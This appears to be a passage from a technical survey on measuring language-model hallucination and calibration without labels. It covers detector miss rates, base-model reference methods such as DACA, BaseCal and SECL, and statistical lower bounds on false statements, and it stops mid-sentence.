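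The team then tested 14 published detection and mitigation methods with these two models on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They labelled the questions under two schemes. Scheme 1 used only instructions to answer, while Scheme 2 added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table breaks down the errors and shows how the seven uncertainty-based detectors performed. A miss is an incorrect response that a detector fails to flag.

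| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme 1: share of errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Scheme 1: mean detector score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Scheme 1: miss rate | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Scheme 2: share of errors | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Scheme 2: mean detector score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Scheme 2: miss rate | 50% | 36% | 31% |

Under both schemes, the detectors were more likely to flag expressed uncertainty than either kind of confident error. A test set with many uncertain answers would therefore overstate how well they catch confident errors. Performance also varied widely between methods. The average miss rate for confabulations was 50%, with a standard deviation of 34 points across the seven detectors.

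Most of the confident errors that these detectors missed were semantic illusions, which some rephrasing would have corrected, rather than the confabulations that Kim, Gal and colleagues call a blind spot. Based on the shares in the table, missed semantic illusions make up about 23% of all errors under Scheme 2, and missed confabulations about 2% (0.04 × 0.50). Under Scheme 1, the figures are 22% and 12%.

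The type of signal also mattered. Methods that read doubt from the model's words were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Methods that used the model's internal states were best at finding confabulations. Each group had only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group. Correcting the errors was harder than finding them. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but at most 4% of the confabulations. Only methods that used outside knowledge did much better on confabulations, correcting about 20%.

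### Why these labels do not give the confident-error rate

The three labels describe how a model behaves on a question over many prompts, while the confident-error rate concerns the answer that a user received, so the two can disagree. Suppose a model wrongly states, without hedging, that a town was founded in 1850. If nine paraphrases of the question produce other wrong dates and one produces "I don't know", the question counts as expressed uncertainty and not as a hallucination, although the user received a confident error. If the model instead declines to answer at first and one paraphrase then produces the correct date, the question counts as a semantic illusion, although the user read nothing false.

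The instruction added in the second scheme raised the share of expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. If both schemes used the same original prompt, as their definitions imply, the original responses did not change. An original response that expressed doubt, on a question where no variant was right, would already have had this label under Scheme 1. So nearly all of the extra 30 points must be confident wrong answers to questions on which the model can be led to admit doubt. When the detectors flagged these answers, they were finding errors that a user would see stated with confidence.

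Computing an error rate from the labels would therefore give the wrong result. If the 120 confident errors among the 800 answers split as under Scheme 2, about 38 would count as expressed uncertainty. Leaving these out would lower the apparent error rate from 15% to 10%, even though the answers were the same.

Assigning the labels also requires gold answers, because the original response and each variant must be marked right or wrong. Without gold answers, an operator can still check whether the answers change between paraphrases and whether the model says "I don't know" when invited to express doubt. Both could serve as risk signals, but the study does not report how often that invitation makes a model abandon a correct answer, so the value of the second signal is unclear.

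### Which confident errors these signals can catch

The signals work best when the model is guessing, and they can measure its uncertainty even when the answer is fluent and unhedged. If a model picks at random among five equally likely answers, the chance that ten samples all agree is less than one in a million, so semantic entropy will almost certainly be above zero. The answer's token probability will also be low, unless high-probability routine tokens mask this.

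Errors caused by a prompt's wording are harder to catch by repeating the prompt, because the model may repeat them with high certainty. Rephrasing the prompt works better. In the two studies of high-certainty errors, the model by design answered the plain question correctly every time. Comparing that answer with the one given after the longer introduction would have revealed the conflict without labels. The comparison cannot show which answer is right, and it requires a second query.

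The remaining errors are wrong answers that the model gives consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.97, ten samples will all match 74% of the time, and in most other cases only one will differ. Paraphrasing the question produces the same error, and the model will probably rate the answer as correct when asked, because its rating depends on the same training. Combining the four signals helps little because they all fail on the same errors. Another model or an outside source can contradict the answer if it does not contain the same mistake.

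## Correcting overconfidence without labels

A score can rank every wrong answer as riskier than every right one and still greatly underestimate the error rate, as in the earlier example with a perfect AUROC. Such a score needs rescaling, and the standard method uses labels. The methods below rescale a model's confidence, which is 1 minus the risk.

### Why temperature scaling needs labels

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each option. Temperature scaling divides every logit z_i by the same number τ before the conversion:

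p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ).

A τ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, which lowers the model's confidence but never changes which option has the highest probability. Sampling temperature uses the same formula, but τ changes only the reported confidence, after the model has chosen its answer.

Suppose every question has two options and the model always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.95. If 85% of its answers are right, a τ of 1.7 lowers the confidence to the correct 0.85. If only 70% are right, τ has to be 3.5. The model's outputs are identical in both cases, so an evaluator cannot tell from them which τ is correct. Evaluators normally choose the τ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct answers in a labelled sample. Without labels, they need a substitute for the correct answers, and several recent methods use the confidence of a reference model.

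### The base model as a reference

Developers usually build an assistant by pretraining a base model on a large body of text, then post-training it on instructions and human preferences. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares base and post-trained versions of models from four families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The post-trained versions were consistently overconfident, while the base models' confidence was closer to their accuracy.

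*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on TriviaQA, where models answer in their own words. One of its three model families, Olmo2, has public checkpoints from each stage of post-training, and all of them were worse calibrated than the base model.

The base model is usually less accurate, so it cannot simply replace the assistant. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, measured both versions of three 8-billion-parameter models on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. The base models had an ECE of 0.02 to 0.05 and the assistants 0.13 to 0.25, but the assistants were 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate. Part of the gap in ECE may come from the prompts, because the base models answered directly, while the assistants wrote out their reasoning before the team read off the probability of each option. Reasoning that already points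 to one option will make that option look nearly certain.

A base model that is calibrated on its own predictions may also be a poor judge of another model's answers. Suppose that on each of 100 two-option questions, the base assigns 60% probability to option A and 40% to option B, and A is correct on 60 of them, so the base is calibrated. If an assistant answers A on 60 questions and B on 40, the base's average confidence in the assistant's answers is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. That average is the same whether the assistant knows the answers and is right every time, or picks without regard to the truth and is right about 52% of the time.

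*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on five datasets, including mathematics and trivia questions. For every model and dataset, the base model's confidence in the post-trained model's answers performed worse than agreement among repeated samples.

### Fitting the temperature where the models agree

The simplest label-free method chooses the τ that brings the main model's probabilities closest to the base model's on unlabelled questions. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i), where p_i are the base model's probabilities and q_i are the main model's after scaling. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that this method overcorrects and makes the main model underconfident.

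This happens because of questions on which the two models choose different answers. Suppose a question has two options, and the main model gives its answer a probability of 95% while the base model gives that same answer 40%. Scaling can lower the 95% towards 50% but never below it, so the closest fit is an infinite τ. Every such question pushes τ upwards, even though the main model is usually more accurate than the base model and may well be right.

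Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), therefore fits τ only on questions where both models choose the same answer, then applies it to all questions. On MMLU, DACA reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B from 0.237 to 0.086, while temperature scaling with labels reduced it to 0.098. The reference can also be a different model's base. With the Gemma base as reference, DACA reduced the ECE of GPT-4o on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, from 0.212 to 0.070.

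DACA assumes that the main model is about as overconfident on questions where it disagrees with the base model as on questions where they agree. It also assumes that the base model's confidence is accurate on the agreement questions. But if a base model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, it will probably be right on more than 70% of those that a better model also gives. The fitted τ may then make the main model's confidence too low on agreement questions and leave it too high on the rest.

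*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) keeps some of the information that DACA discards. In the paper's tests, a model and its base disagreed on a median of 29% of questions in MedMCQA and 47% in MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Adding back about half of the questions they disagreed on at full weight lowered the ECE, but adding back nearly all of them raised it again.

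SupportCal gives each disagreement question a weight between 0 and 1, while agreement questions keep a weight of 1. The weight multiplies two numbers:

- The base's relative support is its probability for the main model's answer divided by its probability for its own favourite.
- Corroboration is the average of the same ratio over a few other pretrained models of similar size.

If the base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.45 and the main model's answer 0.36, the main model's answer has a relative support of 0.36/0.45 = 0.8. If the ratios for two other models are 0.6 and 0.8, corroboration is their average, 0.7, and the question's weight is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

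With two additional models, average ECE over twelve models on MedMCQA fell from 0.067 with DACA to 0.051. About a third of that reduction came from Gemma 3 4B, whose ECE fell from 0.092 to 0.029. On MathQA, with one additional model, average ECE over seven models fell from 0.078 to 0.057.

*SupportCal* also corrects the theory behind DACA. Luo, Wang and colleagues state that, with k options, the best τ is infinite whenever the base gives the main model's answer less than 1/k, which is true for two options but can fail for more. Suppose the main model's logits for four options are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the base gives them 20%, 78%, 1% and 1%. The base gives the main model's answer, the first option, less than 1/4. But an infinite τ would give every option 25%, which is a poor fit because both models put most of their probability on the first two. The best τ is finite if the average of the main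 model's logits, weighted by the base's probabilities, exceeds their plain average. Here the two averages are 2.86 and 1.48.

SupportCal chooses its additional models without labels. It picks the combination of candidates that gives the main model's answers the most support on disagreement questions. The drawback is that this favours models that give the same answers as the main model, whether those answers are right or wrong.

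### Scoring the answer with the base model

BaseCal replaces the main model's confidence altogether. In its simpler version, ReEval, the main model generates an answer, and the base model takes the question and that answer as input. The confidence is the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. This requires running a second model on every answer.

The other version, Proj, avoids most of that extra computation. It trains a linear map from the main model's final internal state to the base model's, using unlabelled questions and the main model's answers. At run time, it applies the map and passes the result through only the base model's output layer. Both versions need access to the models' weights or token probabilities.

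Tan and colleagues report that ReEval lowers ECE by an average of 43% and Proj lowers it by 35%, compared with the best label-free alternatives. The table gives the ECE for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Own token probabilities | Proj | ReEval | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.209 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
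| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.313 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, ReEval is nearly as good as scaling with labels. On SQuAD it removes almost half of the calibration error, but the estimated error rate could still be off by as much as 30 percentage points. Like the mean log-probability, the average token probability can be high even when the one token that matters has a low probability.

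### Mutual calibration and projection

None of these methods guarantees an improvement. Kong and colleagues look for contradictions between a model's predictions and a reference model's on unlabelled questions. They prove an improvement under the assumption that the reference model is calibrated on its own predictions.

Two models are mutually calibrated if some set of true answers would make both calibrated. In the paper's example, the models predict whether an investment will double in value. The main model predicts 10% for half the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%, while the reference predicts 50% throughout. The main model can be calibrated only if 40% of the investments double, and the reference only if 50% do, so they are not mutually calibrated. Kong and colleagues construct pairs of bets that exploit this contradiction. The bets look favourable at each model's own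 odds but earn the bettor almost 0.1 per case on average, however the investments turn out.

Their method resolves the contradiction in favour of the reference, in two steps:

1. Find the reference-compatible set, which contains every combination of true rates that would leave the reference calibrated. If the rates in the two groups are a and b, this means (a + b)/2 = 0.5.
2. Project the main model's predictions onto this set, meaning replace them with the closest combination in it. Under squared error, the closest point to 10% and 70% is 20% and 80%.

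The result is a fixed rule that turns a prediction of 10% into 20% and one of 70% into 80%, so the reference is no longer needed once the rule exists. The expected squared error falls by

½[(a − 0.1)² − (a − 0.2)² + (b − 0.7)² − (b − 0.8)²] = 0.1(a + b) − 0.09,

which is 0.01 whenever a + b = 1. The individual outcomes make no difference, provided that half of the investments double:

| True rates in the two groups | Squared error before | Squared error after | ECE before | ECE after |
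|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The guarantee covers the loss but not the ECE, which improves only in the first row. In the last row, the main model puts the two groups in the wrong order, and the corrected predictions keep that order.

The general theorem covers squared error, log loss and other strictly proper losses, whose expected value is lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability. The expected loss falls by at least δ for every set of true answers under which the reference is calibrated. Here δ is the distance from the main model's predictions to the compatible set, measured by the Bregman divergence that corresponds to the loss.

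The proof is geometric. The true rates must lie in the compatible set, which is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Moving from a point outside a convex set to the nearest point in it brings you closer to every point in the set, including the unknown true one. The distance δ is zero exactly when the two models are mutually calibrated, and in that case no fixed rule is guaranteed to help.

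An overconfident model can still be mutually calibrated with its reference. In the earlier example of 100 questions, suppose the assistant is completely certain of its 60 A answers and 40 B answers. Its predictions imply that A is correct on 60% of questions. The base model's predictions imply the same, so the assistant's confidence is not corrected. This is true whether the assistant is right on all 100 questions or only 52.

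### When the reference is miscalibrated

In the investment example, suppose the true share of investments that double is r instead of 50%. The correction then lowers the expected loss by 0.2r − 0.09. If 45% of the investments double, the correction has no effect on the expected loss. If 40% double, the main model's average was already correct, and the correction raises the expected loss by 0.01.

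Kong and colleagues' general bound for this case is that the loss falls by at least A − B√ε, where A is the distance moved by the projection, B measures how much the projection changes the gradient of the loss's convex generator, and ε is the reference's average calibration error, summed over the possible outcomes. The square root makes the bound weak when ε is small but not zero. In the investment example, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the true rate is within 0.25 percentage points of 50%, although the correction helps at any rate above 45%.

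### Experiments with three model families

Kong and colleagues used the base versions of Qwen3-8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B to correct the confidence of the post-trained versions on MMLU, MMLU-Redux and CommonsenseQA. They rounded confidences to the nearest 0.01 and learned the correction from 1,531 unlabelled questions for the first two benchmarks and 9,741 for CommonsenseQA. The projection minimised a loss that penalises both wrong answers and inaccurate confidence.

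The table gives the ECE for two of the benchmarks. "Average" is a simple baseline that takes the mean of the main model's and the base model's confidences, which requires running the base model on every question.

| Benchmark and model | Base | Uncorrected | Projection | DACA | Average | Scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, Qwen3 | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.099 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
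| MMLU-Redux, LLaMA | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.101 | 0.036 |
| MMLU-Redux, Ministral | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.091 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen3 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| CommonsenseQA, LLaMA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.061 | 0.047 |
| CommonsenseQA, Ministral | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.167 | 0.023 | 0.111 |

The projection reduced ECE by more than 40% in every row, with almost no change in accuracy. On the full MMLU test, it lowered Qwen3's ECE from 0.149 to 0.050. The projection's improvement is guaranteed, but it isn't always the largest. DACA had a lower squared error in all four Qwen3 and LLaMA rows. Averaging the two confidences gave a lower ECE than the projection in five of the six rows, though the difference was negligible in the first.

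LLaMA's results also show that a low ECE does not guarantee a good reference. Its base model had the lowest ECE of the three on both benchmarks, yet LLaMA had the most error left after the projection. Kong and colleagues explain that this base model had low confidence in many of its answers, which gave the method less information. In the extreme case, a reference that gives every option the same probability is calibrated if the options are in random order, but it provides almost no information. When the team used such a reference for Qwen3 on CommonsenseQA, the ECE hardly changed.

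The projection also needs a finite list of possible predictions, and the optimisation problem gets larger as that list grows. Kong and colleagues therefore warn that applying the projection directly to open-ended answers may be computationally infeasible.

### Using the model's own judgement as the reference

SECL, the method in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, April 2026), needs no second model. It builds on evidence that a model's judgement of whether an answer is true can be better calibrated than the confidence it states while answering. A theorem relating generation errors to classification errors supports this.

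The method works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question and states its confidence on a ten-point scale.
2. The original model judges whether the answer is true, then does the same for alternative answers. Dividing the probability among all these candidates offsets the model's tendency to call any answer true.
3. If the two confidences differ by more than one point on the scale, a small update to added weights moves the stated confidence towards the judgement. With a stated confidence of 0.90 and a judgement of 0.30, the method caps the correction at 0.15 and takes half of it, so the training target is 0.825.
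4. Training runs in bursts of 50 questions, whenever a change in the entropy of the model's outputs suggests that a new kind of question has arrived.

Hedna and colleagues tested SECL on 2,000 questions, 500 each from a school mathematics set, MMLU, a school science set and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. They gave the models the four sets one after another.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, judgement | ECE, SECL | ECE, SECL in reverse order | AUROC, stated | AUROC, judgement | AUROC, SECL |
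|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

ECE fell by between 56% and 78% with the question sets in their original order, and by between 16% and 60% in reverse order, so the size of the reduction depends partly on the order. SECL also made the ranking of answers worse on three of the four models, and Phi's AUROC of 0.521 is close to random. The judgement itself ranks answers better than SECL on every model, so it is the better choice for deciding which answers to withhold.

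The team also replaced the judgement with agreement among ten samples as the training target, which raised Llama 3.2-3B's ECE to 0.432. Hedna and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in the sampling signal. But their appendix reports an ECE of 0.093 for that signal when used directly, which is better than the model's stated confidence. Overconfidence in the signal therefore does not fully explain the failure, and a signal that works well when used directly may not be a good training target.

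The methods differ mainly in what stands in for the correct answers:

| Method | What replaces the labels | Main assumption | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | Base's probabilities on agreement questions | Overconfidence is similar where the models disagree | Multiple choice |
| SupportCal | Base's probabilities, with disagreements weighted by support | Support from pretrained models is a sign of correctness | Multiple choice |
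| BaseCal | Base's probability for the main model's answer | The base is calibrated on another model's answers | Short free-form answers, multiple choice |
| Projection | Base's predictions over all questions | The base is calibrated on its own predictions | Multiple choice |
| SECL | The model's own true/false judgement | That judgement is better calibrated than stated confidence | Four small models, mathematics and multiple choice |

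### When both models share a false belief

A model and its base learned mostly from the same text, so they are likely to share more errors than the unrelated models discussed earlier, whose errors were also correlated. Suppose the base gives 600 of the 800 answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other 200 a confidence of 0.55. If it is calibrated on these answers, 30 of the first group and 90 of the second are wrong, and the mean risk matches the true error rate of 15%.

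Calibration therefore accounts for some shared false beliefs. The base model cannot identify the 30 wrong answers in the first group, but it estimates their number correctly. Suppose the questions involve a common misconception, and another 60 answers in the first group are wrong, with both models as confident as before. The true error rate rises to 22.5%, but the mean risk stays at 15%.

BaseCal would leave the confidence at 95%. DACA and SupportCal would count the 60 questions as cases of agreement and give them full weight. The projection would find no contradiction on these questions, and SECL's true/false judgement would probably mark the false answers as true. More unlabelled questions would not help, as with agreement between models.

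The TruthfulQA results suggest that listing alternatives can help with some misconceptions. Llama 3.2-3B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.30 on these questions, so it was usually higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. SECL's training raised this AUROC only to 0.45. The model's true/false judgement, which compared its answer with the other options, reached 0.82. But the correct answer was always among those options, and for an open question the model has to generate the correct alternative itself.

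### Three meanings of "label-free"

All five methods are label-free in fitting, meaning that they calculate the correction without using correct answers. "Label-free" can also mean choosing the reference model or the settings without labels, or evaluating the result without them.

SECL is the clearest example of a method whose settings were chosen using labels. Its true/false judgement depends on its own temperature, and the value chosen for each model is the one with the lowest ECE in the paper's comparison, which requires knowing which answers were right. For Llama 3.2-3B, the chosen temperature of 0.7 gave the judgement an ECE of 0.065. A temperature of 3.0, the best for Llama 3.1-8B, would have given 0.247, which is worse than the ECE of the stated confidence that SECL is supposed to correct. Hedna and colleagues also selected the four models because their judgements were better calibrated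 than their stated confidence. On Qwen 2.5-3B, the judgement was not better calibrated at any temperature they tried, and SECL produced no improvement.

An evaluator can choose a model's own base as the reference without new labels, but the evidence for that choice comes from labelled benchmarks. SupportCal selects its additional references without labels, but its paper reports results for two different numbers of references and gives no label-free way to choose between them. Kong and colleagues suggest checking the reference on a small labelled sample when nothing else supports the choice. In eight of their nine combinations of model and benchmark, fewer than 200 labelled questions on average were enough to confirm that the base had the lower ECE, while the ninth took 750. An evaluator with 100 verified answers could also estimate the error rate directly, with a standard error of about 3.6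 percentage points if the true rate is 15%.

Every ECE above was measured on questions with known answers, and these values do not transfer reliably to other questions. BaseCal's ReEval had an ECE of 0.03 for Llama on TriviaQA and 0.30 for the same model on SQuAD. Someone who applies ReEval to unchecked answers gets an estimated error rate but cannot tell from the outputs whether its calibration is closer to the TriviaQA result or the SQuAD result.

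## Estimating an overall error rate from assumptions about the data

The methods described so far score each answer and then average the scores. An evaluator who wants only the overall error rate can instead start from an assumption about how the data arose. One approach is to assume that the model's predictions follow the rules of Bayesian inference and calculate how often it will give unlikely answers. Another is to count the facts that appear only once in the training data and use that count to derive a minimum rate of false statements.

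### Likely answers and the posterior hallucination rate

In *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) study in-context learning, where the prompt contains worked examples of a task and the model continues the pattern. In their opening example, the prompt has four news snippets with the labels Sports, Science, World and Business, then a fifth snippet about two canoeists. Llama-2-7B answered 24 times and gave a wrong label six times, an error rate of 25%. Three of the six wrong labels were "Olympics" and one was "Athletics". These four labels fit the topic roughly but were not on the list of permitted labels, which more examples would have made clearer.

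The mechanism f is the hidden rule that generates the answers in a task. For a question x, a (1 − ε)-likely set A(f, x) is a set of answers whose total probability under f is at least 1 − ε. An answer outside this set counts as a hallucination. If f is a straight line plus normally distributed noise and ε is 0.05, the likely set can be the central 95% interval around the line.

Let D be the examples in the prompt and f* the true mechanism. The true hallucination rate is the probability that the model's answer falls outside the likely set:

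h*(f*, x) = P(y ∉ A(f*, x)), with y drawn from the model's predictions p(y | x, D).

Since nobody knows f*, the posterior hallucination rate averages this quantity over all the mechanisms that could have produced the examples, weighted by their probability given D:

h(x) = E[h*(F, x) | D].

A language model gives probabilities for answers but not for mechanisms. The estimation procedure gets around this by having the model invent more examples:

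1. The model generates new question–answer pairs, each of which joins the prompt before the model generates the next.
2. The model answers x several times with this extended prompt. The ε-quantile of the answers' log-probabilities becomes the cut-off.
3. The model answers x several times with the original prompt.
4. The procedure computes the log-probability of each of these answers under the extended prompt and records the share that falls below the cut-off.
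5. It repeats all this with newly invented examples and averages the shares.

Suppose a model labels a film review "positive" 80% of the time and "negative" 20%. In eight of ten extended prompts, the probability of "positive" rises to 97%, and in the other two it falls to 12%. With ε = 0.75, the less likely label always counts as a hallucination. That label is "negative" in the eight prompts, which the model originally gave 20% of the time, and "positive" in the other two, which it originally gave 80% of the time. The estimate is therefore 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%. With ε = 0.05, a label counts only if its probability is below 5%. Only "negative" in the eight prompts meets this condition, so the estimate is 0.8 × 20% = 16%.

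### The assumption of Bayesian predictions

The procedure relies on Doob's theorem. A growing set of examples from one mechanism eventually identifies that mechanism, so averaging over endless invented continuations is equivalent to averaging over mechanisms. This requires that the order of the examples carries no information and that the model predicts as a Bayesian who averages over mechanisms would. Jesson and colleagues call these assumptions strong.

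The second assumption can be tested, because a Bayesian's current prediction equals the average of the predictions after the invented examples. The film review example satisfies this, since 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 12% = 80%. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this property in language models and, as Jesson and colleagues report, found several settings where it fails. The predictions also moved further from the Bayesian ones as the invented continuation grew longer, which is a problem for the method because the theorem requires long continuations. Jesson and colleagues reply that the tests are stringent and that the estimate can be useful even if the model is only roughly Bayesian.

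### Synthetic and language experiments

The synthetic experiment used a known true mechanism, so the team could compare the estimated rate with the true one. They trained a network on noisy points from randomly generated functions, then compared the two rates on 200 new functions. They set ε to 0.05, and for the plotted examples they used 40 continuations of 100 invented points and 2,000 sampled answers. Both rates fell as the number of real examples grew. The estimate was close to the true rate when there were few examples but too low when there were more.

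Jesson and colleagues attribute this underestimate partly to imperfect predictions by the network and partly to the posterior and true rates being different quantities. The second explanation could explain differences on single functions, but hardly a consistent underestimate. The posterior rate is the expected value of the true rate, so for an exactly Bayesian model the two should agree on average over many functions.

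In the language experiments, Llama-2-7B performed six classification tasks with 2 to 32 examples in the prompt. For each number of examples, the team used 50 sets of examples and ten test questions. Each continuation had only five invented pairs, and the team used ten continuations and 50 sampled answers.

With ε = 0.05, the estimate closely followed a "model hallucination rate" on all six tasks. This rate uses real examples with correct labels instead of invented ones, but the model's own probabilities still determine which answers count as unlikely. The agreement therefore shows that the invented examples are a good substitute for real ones, but it doesn't show that the answers are right.

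Jesson and colleagues found that, with ε = 0.75, the estimate was close to the actual error rate for film-review sentiment, subjectivity and news topics. The two diverged for matching medical questions and for two tasks on whether one sentence implies another, where Llama's accuracy was close to random guessing. The researchers conclude that the estimate predicts errors if ε is above 0.5 and the model does better than chance at the task.

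The first condition makes sense for tasks with two labels. The less likely label always has a probability below 0.5, so it counts as a hallucination for any ε above 0.5. The estimate is then the probability that the model's answer differs from the one it would favour after seeing the invented examples. This makes it another measure of self-consistency, so it is close to zero if the model favours the same wrong label in every extended prompt.

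Checking the second condition requires labels to tell whether the model beats chance. The examples in the prompt are also questions with correct answers. The method therefore needs a few labels for the task, though not one for the question being assessed.

### Why an unlikely answer is not the same as a false one

An unlikely answer can be true and still count as a hallucination. When answers are continuous and ε is 0.05, this can happen to 5% of the answers that the true mechanism generates. At ε = 0.75 the figure is 75%, so the setting that worked for classification would be useless for regression. A correct answer can also fall outside the likely set because its wording is unusual. "I don't know" can fall outside it too if none of the examples contains an abstention, although the confident-error rate excludes abstentions.

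A false answer can also be likely. Suppose the mechanism is people answering a quiz question about the capital of Australia, where 70% write Canberra and 30% write Sydney. With ε = 0.05, Sydney is in the likely set, so it does not count as a hallucination.

Jesson and colleagues therefore claim only that the posterior hallucination rate covers errors that arise because the prompt contains too few relevant examples. It does not cover errors that arise because the model cannot do the task or never learned the fact. A follow-up workshop paper only begins to address those errors, which are probably more important for an assistant that answers factual questions without examples.

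### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

The second approach starts from the training data and concerns errors on facts that the model never learned. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 statements, in which 200 facts appear once and 160 facts appear five times each. The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next statement will be a fact not yet in the sample. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The estimate equals the share of statements that appear exactly once, which here is 200/1,000, or 20%.

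To see why, remove one statement at random and look for it among the other 999. It is missing only if it was one of the 200 that appear once, which happens 20% of the time. The next statement from the same source should be new about as often.

The estimate needs no assumption about how common each fact is, but its general guarantee is loose in small samples. With 95% probability, the estimate is within 16 percentage points of the truth for 1,000 statements and within about half a point for a million.

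### The Kalai–Vempala bound

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses this estimate to set a minimum on how often a pretrained model generates false statements. The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can infer from other facts. If 20% of the probability in real text lies on facts missing from the training data, a calibrated model also assigns about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the training data doesn't show which are true, so about 20% of what the model generates on such subjects will be false.

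With probability at least 1 − α,

g(H) ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e^(−s)/α − √(6 ln(6/α)/n).

- g(H) is the share of the model's generated statements that are false.
- MF is the share of the n training statements whose fact appears exactly once.
- Mis(g, p) is the model's miscalibration.
- e^(−s) is an upper limit on the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones.
- The last term allows for sampling error in the Good–Turing estimate.

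Calibration here concerns how often a statement occurs, unlike the calibration of a risk score, which concerns how often answers are wrong. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in the source of the training text. To compute Mis, one sorts the statements into bins by the model's probability, then spreads the source's total probability in each bin evenly over the statements in that bin. Mis is half the sum of the absolute differences between these evened-out probabilities and the model's. All wordings of a fact count as one statement, which Kalai and Vempala acknowledge makes Mis intractable to compute for many models.

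The bound assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text has no errors, and that the documents are drawn independently from one source. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026) explains this last assumption as meaning that no reliable signal outside the training text separates true statements from false ones. If unseen statements can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, and up to r times as frequent, the third term grows by a factor of r. If only the limit on likelihood holds, it grows by a factor of rn.

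No general lower bound can be much higher than MF, because Kalai and Vempala construct a nearly calibrated model whose rate of false statements is at most MF. The model repeats a random training fact with probability 1 − MF and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random.

The bound also depends on the type of fact. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates the distinction between arbitrary facts, which a model has to observe, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic. They also see none for errors on references to books and articles, because most of these appear many times in the training text. Models nevertheless invented many references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

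### Testing the bound on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on this relationship. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone, on 10,000 facts about films, each made up of items such as an actor, a co-star and a director. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the error rate to stay far below the share of facts seen once.

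Deliberately miscalibrating the models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40%, without changing the share of facts seen once in training. The reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. Two models with the same share of facts seen once can therefore have quite different error rates.

Miao and Kearns also considered treating the bound as an equation to calculate an error rate from the counts, but they found that the coefficients varied too much between model types, model capacities and datasets. Their results support the direction of the relationship but don't provide a way to convert counts into error rates. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for publication.

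### From classifying statements to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general bound that allows for prompts and abstentions. It compares generating an answer with the simpler task of deciding whether a given answer is valid. In its "Is-It-Valid" test, half the items are valid answers from the training distribution and half are wrong answers picked uniformly at random. An answer is classified as valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of wrong answers.

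For a question about someone's birthday, E is 364. Each kind of classification mistake implies errors in generation:

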